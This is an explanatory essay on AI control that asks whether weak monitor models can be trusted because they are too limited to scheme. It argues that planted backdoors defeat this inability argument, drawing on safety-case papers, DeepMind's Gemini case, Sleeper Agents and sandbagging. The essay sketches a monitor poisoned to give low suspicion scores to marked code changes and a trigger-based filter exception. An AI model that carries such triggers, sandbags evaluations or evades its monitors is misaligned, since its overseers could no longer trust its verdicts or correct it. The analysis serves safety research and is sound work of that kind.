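# Planted conditional behaviours and the argument that weak AI monitors can be trusted

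## What is a trusted monitor, and why would weakness earn trust?

An AI monitor is a model that reads another model's actions or outputs and scores or flags them. Developers mostly use monitors on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task on a computer in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. The monitor reads a step, usually before it takes effect, and its verdict determines whether the step goes ahead, stops, or waits for a person to review it.

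One proposal is to monitor an AI agent with a weaker model, and to trust that model because it is weak. The reasoning is that a model too limited to plan a deception cannot be deceiving anyone. This is a serious argument, and developers can test whether a model is that limited. But someone may also have trained the model to respond to certain inputs in a particular way, and weakness is much less clearly evidence against that.

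### Why developers want a model to do the reading

Human review of an agent's actions does not scale, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) explains. A deployed system may take a very large number of actions, and trusted people's time is expensive. Spot checks are a weak remedy because a short run of actions may be enough to cause a catastrophe. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents processed tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) in five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity. A small team can read a thousand conversations, but not tens of millions of trajectories.

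The people who do read are also not very good at it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own files at risk, so the figures may understate how well people do when they care about the code.

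The automated check is itself a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, running on the company's Sonnet 4.6, that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. It works in two passes. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is "block", the model then reasons at length. The first pass alone would stop 8.5% of harmless actions. The second reduces that to 0.4% but lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. Using two passes saves money. A monitor reads nearly every action that could do damage, so the cost per action adds up quickly, and developers have a lasting incentive to keep the monitor cheap.

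They also want the monitor to be small because they worry that it might side with the model it watches. Anthropic's design does not depend on Sonnet 4.6 being incapable of deceit. OpenAI has gone further and used its most powerful models to monitor its own agents. This is sensible for catching careless or overeager behaviour, since a stronger monitor misses less. It is less reassuring if the strong model may itself be deceiving its developer, because a second copy would have no evident reason to report the first.

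### Scheming and planted behaviours

Balesni and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals the developer did not intend. Everything in this definition happens inside the model, which has the goal, recognises that its overseers could stop it, and chooses how to evade them. This will often mean behaving well while somebody is watching.

A planted conditional behaviour, or planted behaviour for short, is a response to certain inputs that someone other than the model trained into it. The trigger is the input feature that switches the behaviour on. The planter is whoever installed it, which could be a person, a group, or conceivably another AI system.

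Suppose a family takes in a grown guard dog. It barks at strangers and otherwise guards the house well, but a former owner taught it to lie down quietly at a particular whistle. The dog is not plotting to rob the family and does not know what a burglary is, but anyone who knows the whistle can walk in. The family might live with the dog for years without finding out.

Computer security researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor. One way to install it is poisoning, which means altering some of a model's training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists backdoor poisoning as a threat both to older predictive systems and to generative ones such as chatbots. It classifies tampering with a model before it reaches its user as a supply-chain attack, much like tampering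 with any other bought-in component.

A developer who relies on a monitor may have to justify doing so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of the safety case would have to show that the monitor is not working against the people who use it. The argument from weakness is meant to show this.

### Shlegeris's argument from incompetence

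The best-known statement of the argument is Buck Shlegeris's short post *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023). Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, credits the original point to Ryan Greenblatt. He imagines a developer who wants a plan for using powerful models safely even if some of them are deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing because it has worked out that this serves a goal of its own, which it will act on later, when it can get away with it. The moment it does so is called the "treacherous turn". Shlegeris thought there was a less than 50% chance that deceptive alignment would become a notable problem before AI makes human workers obsolete, but he considered that likely enough to plan for.

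To make such a plan, the developer has to know which models might be deceptively aligned. Shlegeris knew of no reliable way to find that out by examining a model's goals, so he proposed testing whether the model would be any good at deception, using something like a multiple-choice quiz. Some questions would be about strategy, such as how an AI with hidden aims should carry out a treacherous turn. Others would test situational awareness, the model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it knows what share of its code humans read before running it.

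The developer would then fine-tune the model, training it further on such questions, and score it on questions it had not seen. The extra training is meant to bring out whatever ability the model has. Shlegeris also expected that a model would find it very hard to do badly on purpose after such training, because the developer can check the answers. If the model still cannot do this kind of reasoning within a forward pass (one run through the network, which produces a single word or piece of a word and leaves no room for written notes), it is very unlikely to succeed at a treacherous turn. From talking to GPT-4, then a leading model, he suspected that it would do fairly poorly on the questions.

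So models too incompetent to think through deceptive alignment are "surely" not deceptively aligned, he says. Redwood Research says more bluntly that the easiest way to be sure an AI is not scheming is to note that "it's too dumb to pull that off".

The drawback of this method is that the more capable a model is, the less the test can clear it, and the most capable models are the ones a developer most wants to use. A developer who sorts models this way ends up with smart models it cannot trust, dumb models it can, and some trusted humans, who are expensive. Shlegeris's leading suggestion was to have a trusted model read every command that an untrusted agent proposes, and pass some of them to a person before they run. He did not claim that this would catch everything. The trusted model might miss a bad command, the human might approve one that it flagged, and smart models might turn out always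 to find a way past dumb ones. These are doubts about the monitor's ability to catch bad commands, and they would remain even if its loyalty were certain.

Readers of the post raised several objections to the test. One pointed out that a model could learn to spread its planning over many forward passes. According to the reply, the argument does fail if models get private scratchpads that nobody can read. Another reader worried that a model good at deception would look dumb in testing, and Shlegeris answered with the point about checkable questions. A third objected that a crude strategy, such as misbehaving at random a small percentage of the time, takes very little skill, and that GPT-4 could already almost produce it. The reply was that a model that fails the quiz would be unlikely to arrive at the overall plan, even if it had each piece of the knowledge, and that GPT-4 was close to a conservative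 threshold for concern. If that was right in 2023, a current model such as Sonnet 4.6 is presumably well past the threshold, and anyone who wants to trust a monitor because it is weak must now use a small model.

These objections all concern how well the test measures what a model can work out. Another objection was that a model can be misaligned without being able to think about its own alignment. Shlegeris replied that he was talking about deceptive alignment, in which a system uses its understanding of the world to choose actions that bring about the bad outcome. He said that systems that do harm without such reasoning might also be a problem, and he attributed less than half of his overall probability of an AI catastrophe to deceptive alignment. But he said these systems pose risks by "somewhat different mechanisms", and he preferred to treat them separately.

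That seems a fair answer, and it also limits how far the conclusion reaches. Another commenter made a related point. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people concealing what they want, so a model might pick up deceptive behaviour by imitation without having to invent it. The commenter was thinking of accidents in the training data, but someone planting a behaviour would be doing something similar on purpose.

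### What "trusted" means

A reader also asked Shlegeris whether "trusted" just meant aligned, or also covered models with bad aims that are too dumb to cause harm or have been prevented from causing it. He answered that he mostly meant being sure that the model is not badly misaligned "and thus treating us adversarially". A model can therefore be aligned but untrusted, if it is capable enough that its users have to allow for the possibility of scheming. There should be no models that are trusted and unaligned. By "unaligned" he meant trying to defeat the developer's safety measures in order to grab power.

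A model is trusted in this sense only if its users have grounds for being sure that it is not treating them as an adversary, so a harmless model can still be untrusted. Read literally, this definition would include the guard dog, which does not treat the family as an adversary even though a stranger knows the whistle. But a developer who lets code through because a trusted monitor approved it is relying on a broader reading, in which the monitor is not working against the developer at all, whether on its own account or for anyone else. A model that schemes gets the same verdict under both readings, but a model with a planted behaviour may not, and a quiz on deceptive strategy bears directly only on the narrow one.

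### A company and its code reviewer

A software company might use a strong AI agent to write much of its code. The engineers cannot read every change, so they set up a monitor. They download a small open-weight model, one whose maker has published its parameters for anyone to copy and modify. They then fine-tune it on past code changes that staff and outside contractors have labelled as safe or suspicious. The monitor scores each new change for suspicion. An engineer reads the changes with high scores, and the rest go into the product unread.

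The company then does what Shlegeris recommended. It writes a set of questions on deceptive strategy and situational awareness, trains a copy of the monitor on some of them, and tests it on the rest. The copy does no better than guessing, and further tests that give it more help have the same result. The company concludes that its monitor cannot plan a deception, and its safety case gives this as the reason for trusting the monitor's scores. In this example, the tests were good and the finding is true.

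The company did not choose the data on which the open-weight model was first trained, did not watch the maker train it, and does not know everyone who could have altered the files before the download. Some of the labels came from people the company has never met. This is all common, but Vassilev notes in a presentation that open models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks". At some stage, someone could have trained the model to give a low score to any change that carries a particular mark. The training would not need to teach the monitor what the mark was for. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this kind of possibility in their account of scheming.

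The company has good evidence that its monitor cannot plan a deception. Does that finding also exclude a behaviour that someone else put there?

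## How does the inability argument run, and what does it leave open?

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires. Balesni and colleagues include it among the arguments they offer developers who may one day have to show that a model will not cause a catastrophe by scheming. In 2024 developers were already relying mainly on such arguments to show that their models could not cause catastrophic harm. Someone who trusts a monitor because it is too weak to scheme is making the same sort of argument. Balesni and colleagues, who have worked the argument out most fully, say that it is not enough on its own to establish that trust.

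### Three chances multiplied together

Balesni and colleagues write the risk from scheming as a product of three probabilities:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it will)

The developer decides in advance which outcomes are unacceptable. The probability covers the system's whole life, because a scheming model might do damage during training or testing. Balesni and colleagues did not expect anyone to estimate the numbers reliably, and used the formula mostly to sort arguments. A developer can argue that the model is unable to scheme, that it would not scheme even if it could, or that its scheming would not cause serious harm, either because it lacks the skills or because safeguards would stop it. They thought the science was not mature enough for a safety case to rest mainly on the claim that a capable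 model would not scheme.

Because the probabilities multiply, one very small probability is enough to keep the risk low. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a monitor can scheme, the risk from its scheming is at most 1 in 1,000, even if it would certainly scheme when able and certainly succeed. This is why the argument suits weak models so well. The developer doesn't need a theory of the model's goals or an estimate of how much harm it could do.

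The left-hand side of the formula is narrower than it might look, though. It gives the risk that a *scheming* AI causes a bad outcome. A developer who wants the whole risk has to add everything else:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(unacceptable outcome through scheming) + P(unacceptable outcome in any other way)

Suppose the company with the code-reviewing monitor initially estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor will let through a disastrous change because it is scheming, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will do so because of a planted behaviour. Flawless tests of the monitor's ability to scheme could reduce the risk from scheming to almost nothing. The risk from a planted behaviour would still be 1 in 1,000, however many of these tests the company ran.

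### What a model must be able to do in order to scheme

The tests look for an ability that Balesni and colleagues call scheming reasoning. To have it, a model with a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it must be able to realise that somebody with opposing goals can use some kind of oversight to affect whether it succeeds. It must also be able to see that it should play along with the overseers for now, evade or disempower them, or try to change what they want, and then do so. Balesni and colleagues regard this ability as a prerequisite for every harmful behaviour of a scheming model.

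This is a fairly low bar, since a model only has to come up with scheming as a strategy and carry it out in some settings. That helps the argument, because a model that cannot do even this is unlikely to manage a long deception in a real company.

They also distinguish forms of scheming reasoning by how easily an overseer could notice them. A model might write its intentions openly in its output. A more capable one might disguise them there, for instance by giving ordinary words a private meaning. The hardest form to notice leaves no trace in the visible output, because the model reasons in a scratchpad that nobody reads or entirely within the network. If a model can scheme only by writing notes to itself, it cannot scheme in a job that gives it nowhere to write them. Many monitors have such a job because they only return a score.

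### How tests are supposed to show that the ability is missing

A capability evaluation has four steps in the account that Balesni and colleagues give, although evaluators usually leave some of them implicit.

1. The evaluators draw a graph of the capabilities that could lead to the harm, with arrows to show how each one depends on others. For scheming, the graph might have scheming reasoning at the top, and below it some knowledge of how developers oversee models and an ability to plan several moves ahead.
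2. They write tasks that measure the capabilities in the graph.
3. They run the tasks, and turn the results into a probability that the model can do each one.
4. They combine these into a single probability that the model has the capability at the top.

A low final number shows inability only if four assumptions hold. The graph must include every capability that could let the system do harm in its setting, and there is no agreed procedure for establishing this. The set of tasks must also be complete, or poor results on the existing tasks must reliably predict poor results on unwritten ones. The tasks must be relevant, meaning realistic enough for the model's performance on them to predict its behaviour in use. Some gap between the tasks and real use will always remain, and Balesni and colleagues expect it to grow as models take on more complicated work.

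The last assumption is sufficient elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, so that a low score reflects inability. It can fail if the evaluators give the model poor instructions or the wrong tools, or if the model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues warn that when a test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires, evaluators can't dismiss sandbagging by arguing that a model too weak to scheme is also too weak to sandbag, since that would assume the result. The main remedy they discuss is to fine-tune the model on good answers before testing it, much as in Shlegeris's quiz.

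That remedy works only if the model cannot resist the training and the example answers come from a source at least as capable as the model would be if it were trying. The answers must also suit the model's strengths. If a model solves physics problems best by simulation, but evaluators train it only on algebraic solutions, it may score lower than it could have. The method works best on multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately, because the test questions can then be exactly the same kind as the training questions. When a model reasons at length or acts in many steps, its earlier output becomes part of its input, which may then differ from anything in the training examples.

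These conditions look achievable for a small monitor that only returns scores. It is hard to imagine such a model resisting its own training, and a multiple-choice quiz is close to its normal work. Balesni and colleagues mention that someone could deliberately train a model to underperform in evaluations, which would itself be a planted behaviour, but they treat this possibility as outside their scope.

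### The assumption that Balesni and colleagues added

After listing the assumptions that any capability evaluation makes, Balesni and colleagues add one for the scheming inability argument, in a short subsection called "Additional assumption". They assume that a model without scheming reasoning will not cause any of the unacceptable outcomes they associate with scheming.

Balesni and colleagues then describe how the inability argument could fail. One danger they consider is a model that strategically inserts vulnerabilities into the code of critical infrastructure. A model could do this without scheming, because a malicious human or another AI system might fine-tune it to carry out such a plan, even if it could not have devised or executed the plan without the fine-tuning. Their example is Sleeper Agents, a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert code vulnerabilities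 under certain conditions. Balesni and colleagues do not count such models as schemers, but they think "comprehensive safety cases" should address models that can cause harm without being capable of scheming reasoning.

They also name three kinds of evidence that could support the assumption. A developer could argue that nobody has poisoned the model's data, because strict security kept out malicious insiders and supply-chain attacks. It could also argue that the model would be unable to cause harm even after such fine-tuning, or that control measures would catch the harmful behaviour during deployment.

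They acknowledged the gap around planted behaviours, gave an example of it and suggested ways to fill it, so it would be unfair to say that they overlooked it. It was also legitimate for an argument about scheming to leave out catastrophic risks from misuse, as they said at the beginning they would. They noted that people could bring about many of the same scenarios, but chose to concentrate on those in which the AI is the main actor.

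Problems arise when someone uses the result to support more than that, as happens later in the same report. In its worked example, a developer uses an agent to write training data for other models and worries that the agent will poison it. The first safeguard is a less capable model that scores the agent's output. Balesni and colleagues treat this monitor as trusted only because it fails the tests for visible scheming reasoning. Yet their list of ways a capable AI could sabotage other systems includes poisoning the training data of safety monitors. They meant the example only as an illustration, and the imagined developer soon abandons the weak monitor for a different reason, because it misses too much. But they still call the monitor "trusted" without the additional assumption that had qualified the word.

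The three kinds of evidence are also harder to use for a monitor than for most models. The argument that a model could not cause harm even after malicious fine-tuning may be convincing for a small model that would have to hack a power station to hurt anyone. But a monitor can cause harm by giving a low score to something that deserves a high one, and any working monitor can give a low score. The argument from control measures is harder to use because the monitor is one of those measures. If it fails to flag a bad change, another check has to catch it, and the company in the example set up the monitor because its engineers could not read everything. That leaves mostly the argument that nobody tampered with the model's data, and no test of the model's reasoning can show whether anyone did.

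### The argument in numbered steps

For a weak monitor, the whole argument comes to this:

1. A model can scheme only if it is capable of scheming reasoning.
2. If the monitor were capable of scheming reasoning, the tests would show it. (This step relies on the assumptions of complete capabilities, complete tasks, relevant tasks and sufficient elicitation.)
3. The tests do not show it.
4. Therefore the monitor cannot scheme.
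5. A monitor that cannot scheme is not working against the people who use it, either on its own account or for anyone else. **(A planted behaviour breaks this step.)**
6. Therefore the monitor is not working against the people who use it.

If someone has trained the monitor to give a low score to any change that carries a certain mark, steps 1 to 4 still hold. The monitor cannot scheme, and the tests are right about that. But step 5 is false for this monitor, so step 6 does not follow.

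Someone might defend step 5 by citing its wording, since Balesni and colleagues refer to unacceptable outcomes "from the scheming threat model". If that means outcomes that a model causes by scheming, the assumption is true almost by definition, because a model that cannot scheme causes nothing by scheming. But it then supports only the conclusion that the monitor is not scheming, which step 4 has already given. If it means the kinds of outcome that people fear from scheming, such as hidden flaws in important code, the assumption is substantive, and a planted behaviour is a counterexample. Their discussion only makes sense on this wider reading, because otherwise a fine-tuned saboteur would not threaten the assumption.

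Better tests cannot fix step 5 either. They make steps 2 and 3 more secure, and another year of elicitation will make a developer more confident of step 4, but none of this work addresses who trained the monitor or on what data.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a scheming inability case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Unlike the argument above, the case gives reasons for a version of step 5. Its main claim was that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported on it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues.

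The inability argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned AI can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. DeepMind supported this with published work and its own analysis of threats. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on its performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If both premises hold, the model cannot cause severe harm, whatever its goals.

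If it were true in general that severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness, a weak monitor would be safe even with a trigger planted in it, because it presumably has neither. The reviewers did not think DeepMind had established this claim. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software deployment sent over four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. Neither case required stealth, and the damage came from access to a sensitive system and the failure of ordinary checks.

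CrowdStrike is the better of the two examples, because Knight Capital's losses fall well short of $1 billion, the financial threshold in the reviewers' definition of severe harm. The reviewers wrote that definition themselves because DeepMind gave none. They wanted only to show that a single accepted change can do enormous damage under normal oversight. CrowdStrike shows this even if, since both events were accidents, people may be less careful about them than about an insider who means them harm.

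They also argued that an AI without situational awareness could still cause harm if its surroundings supply the information or access it would otherwise have to obtain for itself. This applies to planted behaviours because the person who plants one can supply these things in advance. The planter knows what the monitor is for, chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to use, and decides what the monitor should do when the trigger appears. The planter therefore needs stealth and situational awareness, but the monitor does not.

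The reviewers also found it hard to tell which risks the case was meant to cover. DeepMind's framework for managing severe risks sorts them into misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment. The reviewers observed that these categories do not cover risks that combine them, such as misuse together with misalignment. They could not tell whether the Gemini case covered human misuse combined with scheming. DeepMind's headline claim, read literally, covers every way a misaligned model could cause severe harm, but most of the argument is about harm through scheming.

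A planted behaviour falls between misuse and misalignment. It resembles misuse because someone has deliberately turned the model to a harmful purpose. But people usually picture misuse as a user asking a model for help with something dangerous, and here the monitor's user is the victim. It also resembles misalignment because the model does something its developer never intended. But a team looking for misalignment is likely to look for goals the model picked up in training, and the planted behaviour may not come from any goal. The misuse and misalignment teams could each reasonably assume that the other was dealing with it.

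Finally, the reviewers graded how strongly the test results supported each claim, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They based each grade on how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth it would need in a real deployment, which is the claim that matters. They gave the two corresponding claims about situational awareness the same grades.

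Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depend on whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought that only two of the five tests of stealth provided much evidence. One requires the model to cover up what it has done, and the other requires it to word forbidden content so that an automated filter misses it. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging and had tested mainly the bare model, whereas a deployed system has tools, memory and instructions that might make up for what the model lacks.

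There are reasons for some caution about these grades. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, but they had little contact with DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used the case for such a decision or had published it as research. The two reviewers who did the grading found the exercise useful for making them think, but said that its outputs were "not directly useful". Gemini 2.5 Pro is also much more capable than any model people would now choose as a monitor trusted for its weakness, so the same tests might give stronger support for a small model.

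Whether the confirmation was weak or strong hardly matters for planted behaviours, because the grades measure how well the tests support step 4, that the model lacks the abilities in question. Planted behaviours bear on step 5 instead, where they add to the reviewers' objections to the claim that severe harm requires those abilities. One of the reviewers' longer arguments, that testing a product is no substitute for assurance about the process and organisation that made it, comes closer to the missing evidence.

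### The fictional case of RobotCorp

Later in 2026, a mostly different team tried to build on DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. It wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. In most industries, the buyer of a component can use the supplier's safety case as part of its own, so they asked whether RobotCorp could do the same.

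RobotCorp could not easily rely on DeepMind's argument, which covered deployments inside Google and harms far larger than RobotCorp would tolerate. Barrett and colleagues add that DeepMind's case is arguably not an inability case at all, because it assumes that the model works under good oversight. A customer who buys the model does not also get Google's oversight.

So they drafted a new case. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, where unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million. They divided this allowance by cause, with 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice and 1 in 20,000 for harm that doesn't. They then split the second share between scheming and mistakes, with 1 in 40,000 for each. The shares add up to the total, which works only if every possible harm belongs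 to exactly one category.

Barrett and colleagues develop only the part about scheming in any detail. They say openly that malice belongs to a separate safety case about misuse, and mistakes to another, both outside their project. This is a normal way to divide a large piece of work. They assign each harm with more than one cause to the branch that matches its dominant cause. They list as an open doubt that nobody has yet tested this rule on hybrid pathways, in which several causes combine.

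A planted behaviour is a hybrid pathway of this kind. The table shows how the rule applies to four versions of an event in which a trigger causes RobotCorp's agent to write a dangerous flaw into a robot's software.

| Who planted the behaviour | Who sets it off | Branch under the rule | Where someone would have to argue it is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who wants to do harm | The same outsider | Malice | The separate misuse case |
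| An outsider who wants to do harm | An employee, by accident | Malice, if planting is the dominant cause; otherwise mistake | One of the two separate cases |
| Another AI system, which is scheming | An employee, by accident | Scheming, if another system's scheming counts; otherwise mistake | RobotCorp's own case, or the separate case on mistakes |
| A contractor who meant no harm | An employee, by accident | Mistake | The separate case on mistakes |

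An outsider who plants a behaviour and later triggers it is the easier threat to classify, because Barrett and colleagues say elsewhere in the case that harm a person initiates through the system counts as malice. But whether this threat is addressed still depends on what the separate misuse case covers. If that case defines misuse as employees asking the agent for things they should not have, it will not cover someone who altered the model's training data a year before RobotCorp bought the model.

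The case is harder to classify when another AI system planted the behaviour. RobotCorp's definition of scheming requires an agent to pursue an objective intentionally and covertly, and the agent that writes the flaw does not do this. The other system did the scheming, perhaps at another company, and no human acted maliciously. By elimination the flaw looks like a mistake, but that label fits sabotage poorly.

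The boundary of the case adds to the difficulty. RobotCorp undertakes to assure its own installation of the agent, with its particular settings and permissions, but not the base model, which it relies on as supplied. That limit is sensible for a customer, who has no access to Google's training data. But a behaviour planted before delivery would be in the part of the system that RobotCorp does not assure.

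The scheming branch of the case rests on three supports: DeepMind's inability argument, physical limits on what the robots can do, and checks on the agent's code before it goes into the product. Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the inability argument from any future version. They had inherited a long list of unanswered objections with it, and found it incoherent to rely on an argument they criticised elsewhere. They also think inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that in 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

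That last reason applies only to strong models, so someone could accept it and still trust a small monitor because it cannot scheme. The planned change does help with planted behaviours in the coding agent. A physical limit on the force of a robot's arm works the same way whether a flaw in the code came from a scheming agent, a careless one or one with a planted trigger. Much the same is true of checking the code without considering the reasons behind it.

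The change also makes the case depend more on whatever does the checking. If one of RobotCorp's checks were a small AI monitor, someone would have to justify trusting it, most likely by arguing that it is too weak to scheme. Barrett and colleagues require that the coding agent has not written or modified the tools that produce evidence for the case. This rules out the agent as the source of a planted behaviour, but not a person or a different AI system that altered the monitor before RobotCorp acquired it.

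## How does a planted behaviour differ from a strategy the model devises itself?

To scheme on its own, a monitor would need to have the goal of getting bad code into the product, find out how the engineers check changes, choose when to act, and make sure that nothing looks wrong until then. When someone plants the behaviour in a monitor before a company acquires it, that person has already done most of this thinking.

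### Who does the planning

To scheme, the code-reviewing monitor from the earlier example would first need a goal that bad code would serve. It would need to know that engineers read only the changes with high scores, and that a run of strange scores might lead them to retrain or replace it. For each new change, it would have to decide whether to take the risk, and otherwise give the score an honest monitor would give. It would have to do all this while working, with nowhere to make notes.

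A model would probably find it hard to develop a deceptive response unaided. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* quotes the commentator Thane Ruthenis, who sees two ways it could happen. The model could work out the need for deception anew on every pass through its network, but further training might well remove such wasteful computation. Or it could find a way to train the habit into itself, which is very difficult. People who train a deceptive response into a model skip both steps.

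Someone planting a behaviour can take their time, using notes and help from colleagues, a year before the monitor reads its first change. When a marked change arrives, the monitor only has to detect the mark and give a low score, which it can do without any information about its role as a monitor.

The arrangement has a simple form:

f(x) = g(x) if the trigger is absent from x

f(x) = h(x) if the trigger is present in x

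Here x is an input, f is the model the company actually has, g is the behaviour the company expects, and h is the planted response. If a code change disables a password check, g(x) might be a suspicion score of 90 out of 100. For the same change with the mark added, h(x) might be 5.

The model only has to compute g, h and the condition that chooses between them. The formula contains no goal, overseer or plan. For a monitor, g is the difficult part because it involves judging code, an ability the company needs anyway. h is trivial by comparison, since it can be the same low score every time.

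### A filter with one exception

A program much simpler than an AI model, only a few lines long, can contain a planted behaviour. Imagine a filter that holds back any outgoing company email containing the word "confidential". A contractor who once maintained the filter added an exception so that it sends the email if it also contains the phrase "blue heron".

This filter cannot scheme, because it has no goals, cannot plan and has no awareness of being overseen. It would fail every test of scheming reasoning, and nobody would suspect it of failing on purpose. Yet the contractor can use it to get any document out of the company, so it works against the people who rely on its verdicts, in the broad sense that matters to them.

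One such example refutes the general claim that if a system cannot scheme, it is not working against its users. Concluding that a particular system is not working against its users takes some further fact about it, such as who has had the chance to change it. The example does not prove that anyone could do the same to a neural network, which only experiments can settle.

The company could find the exception by reading the program, which would be good evidence about what the program contains. No amount of testing how clever the filter is would have revealed the exception. A neural network has no such line to read, because its behaviour depends on a great many numbers that people cannot easily interpret, so the company would be in a worse position.

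The company wanted to know whether it could rely on the filter. It can't, even though it is also fair to describe the filter as only a tool and the contractor as the one working against the company.

The filter's simplicity helps the company in one respect, because the filter will not develop a new exception if the planted one fails. The exception may stop working if the company adds a second check or starts rewording messages before they reach the filter. A schemer might notice the new arrangement and change its approach, but a fixed planted behaviour stays the same until the planter changes it.

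The contractor also has to remember the phrase or pass it on to somebody. Other triggers occur without the planter's involvement. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, the trigger was a statement in the prompt that the year was 2024, and a behaviour like that would still work if its planter forgot about it. Mowshowitz points out that this difference affects how likely the behaviour is to be discovered. A realistic test of future conditions might set off a trigger that the planter expects other people to supply, but there is no reason to expect test inputs to contain one that the planter intends to supply personally.

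### Scheming in the same form

Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats deceptive alignment, or scheming, as a special kind of backdoor. A model that is aligned in all conditions corresponds to the normal model, g, and a deceptively aligned one corresponds to the backdoored model, f. The trigger is any clue that the model has left its training environment. In a talk of the same title about this work, Hilton (2024), who also calls the problem "scheming", explains that current training methods improve a model's average performance but guarantee little about the worst case.

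The Alignment Research Center distinguishes backdoored models from deceptively aligned ones mainly by their origin. An adversary produces the first, whereas ordinary training produces the second. They also differ in how they detect the trigger, since the backdoored email filter compares letters, while a deceptively aligned model reasons about its circumstances and concludes that it is time to act.

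The researchers acknowledge that their mathematics does not capture the difference between a planted behaviour and a strategy the model devises itself. They studied when a defender could recognise a trigger as it arrives, and assumed that the trigger was chosen at random to make the problem tractable. They warn that a defence that exploits this assumption would probably not work against deceptive alignment, where the trigger depends on the model's own careful reasoning.

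The analogy between scheming and backdoors is still useful here because the implication holds in only one direction. If scheming is a special kind of backdoor, proving that a model has no backdoors would also rule out scheming, but proving that it cannot scheme would not rule out other kinds of backdoor.

### Capability, opportunity and motivation

A scheming AI is somewhat like an employee who means harm, so Barrett and colleagues compared their RobotCorp safety case with guidance on insider risk from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. According to that guidance, malign behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. The RobotCorp case covers capability and opportunity but has little about motivation. It assumes that the coding agent is misaligned and relies on catching or withstanding whatever the agent does.

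If harm requires motive, capability and access, then a model that lacks the capability should be unable to cause it. This inability argument is sound when a single party must have all three, as a lone disgruntled employee would. With a planted behaviour, two parties share them. The planter has the motive and makes the plan, but has no access to the company's code review. The monitor has that access, and the only capability it still needs is to give a low score. Neither could harm the company without the other.

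A planted behaviour comes from whoever trained the model rather than from the model's own scheming, so someone could watch the model for months for signs of cunning or disloyalty and find neither. It would be more useful to find out who trained it.

Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view by a different method. Their comparison led them to say that the risk can be "a witting or unwitting collaboration between AI and humans", or the result of manipulation by an outsider. They also noted that RobotCorp's case omits an AI that helps another malign actor get into the company's systems, because misuse is left to a separate case. They thought this reasonable for a research exercise, but said that in real safety engineering it might mean a team had focused on the wrong risks.

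### Hubinger's two threat models

Sleeper Agents was written with both kinds of danger in mind. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for holes in the company's safety measures, describes them in his interview with Filan, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. He calls them threat models, meaning accounts of how harm could come about.

In model poisoning, somebody plants a behaviour through the training data or by fine-tuning the model, without the developer's knowledge. The model devises the strategy itself in deceptive instrumental alignment, which is much the same as the deceptive alignment that worried Shlegeris. Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but only wants the money. Training rewards a model for giving the answers a nice model would give, and a model can give them because it is nice or because it knows what nice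 models say.

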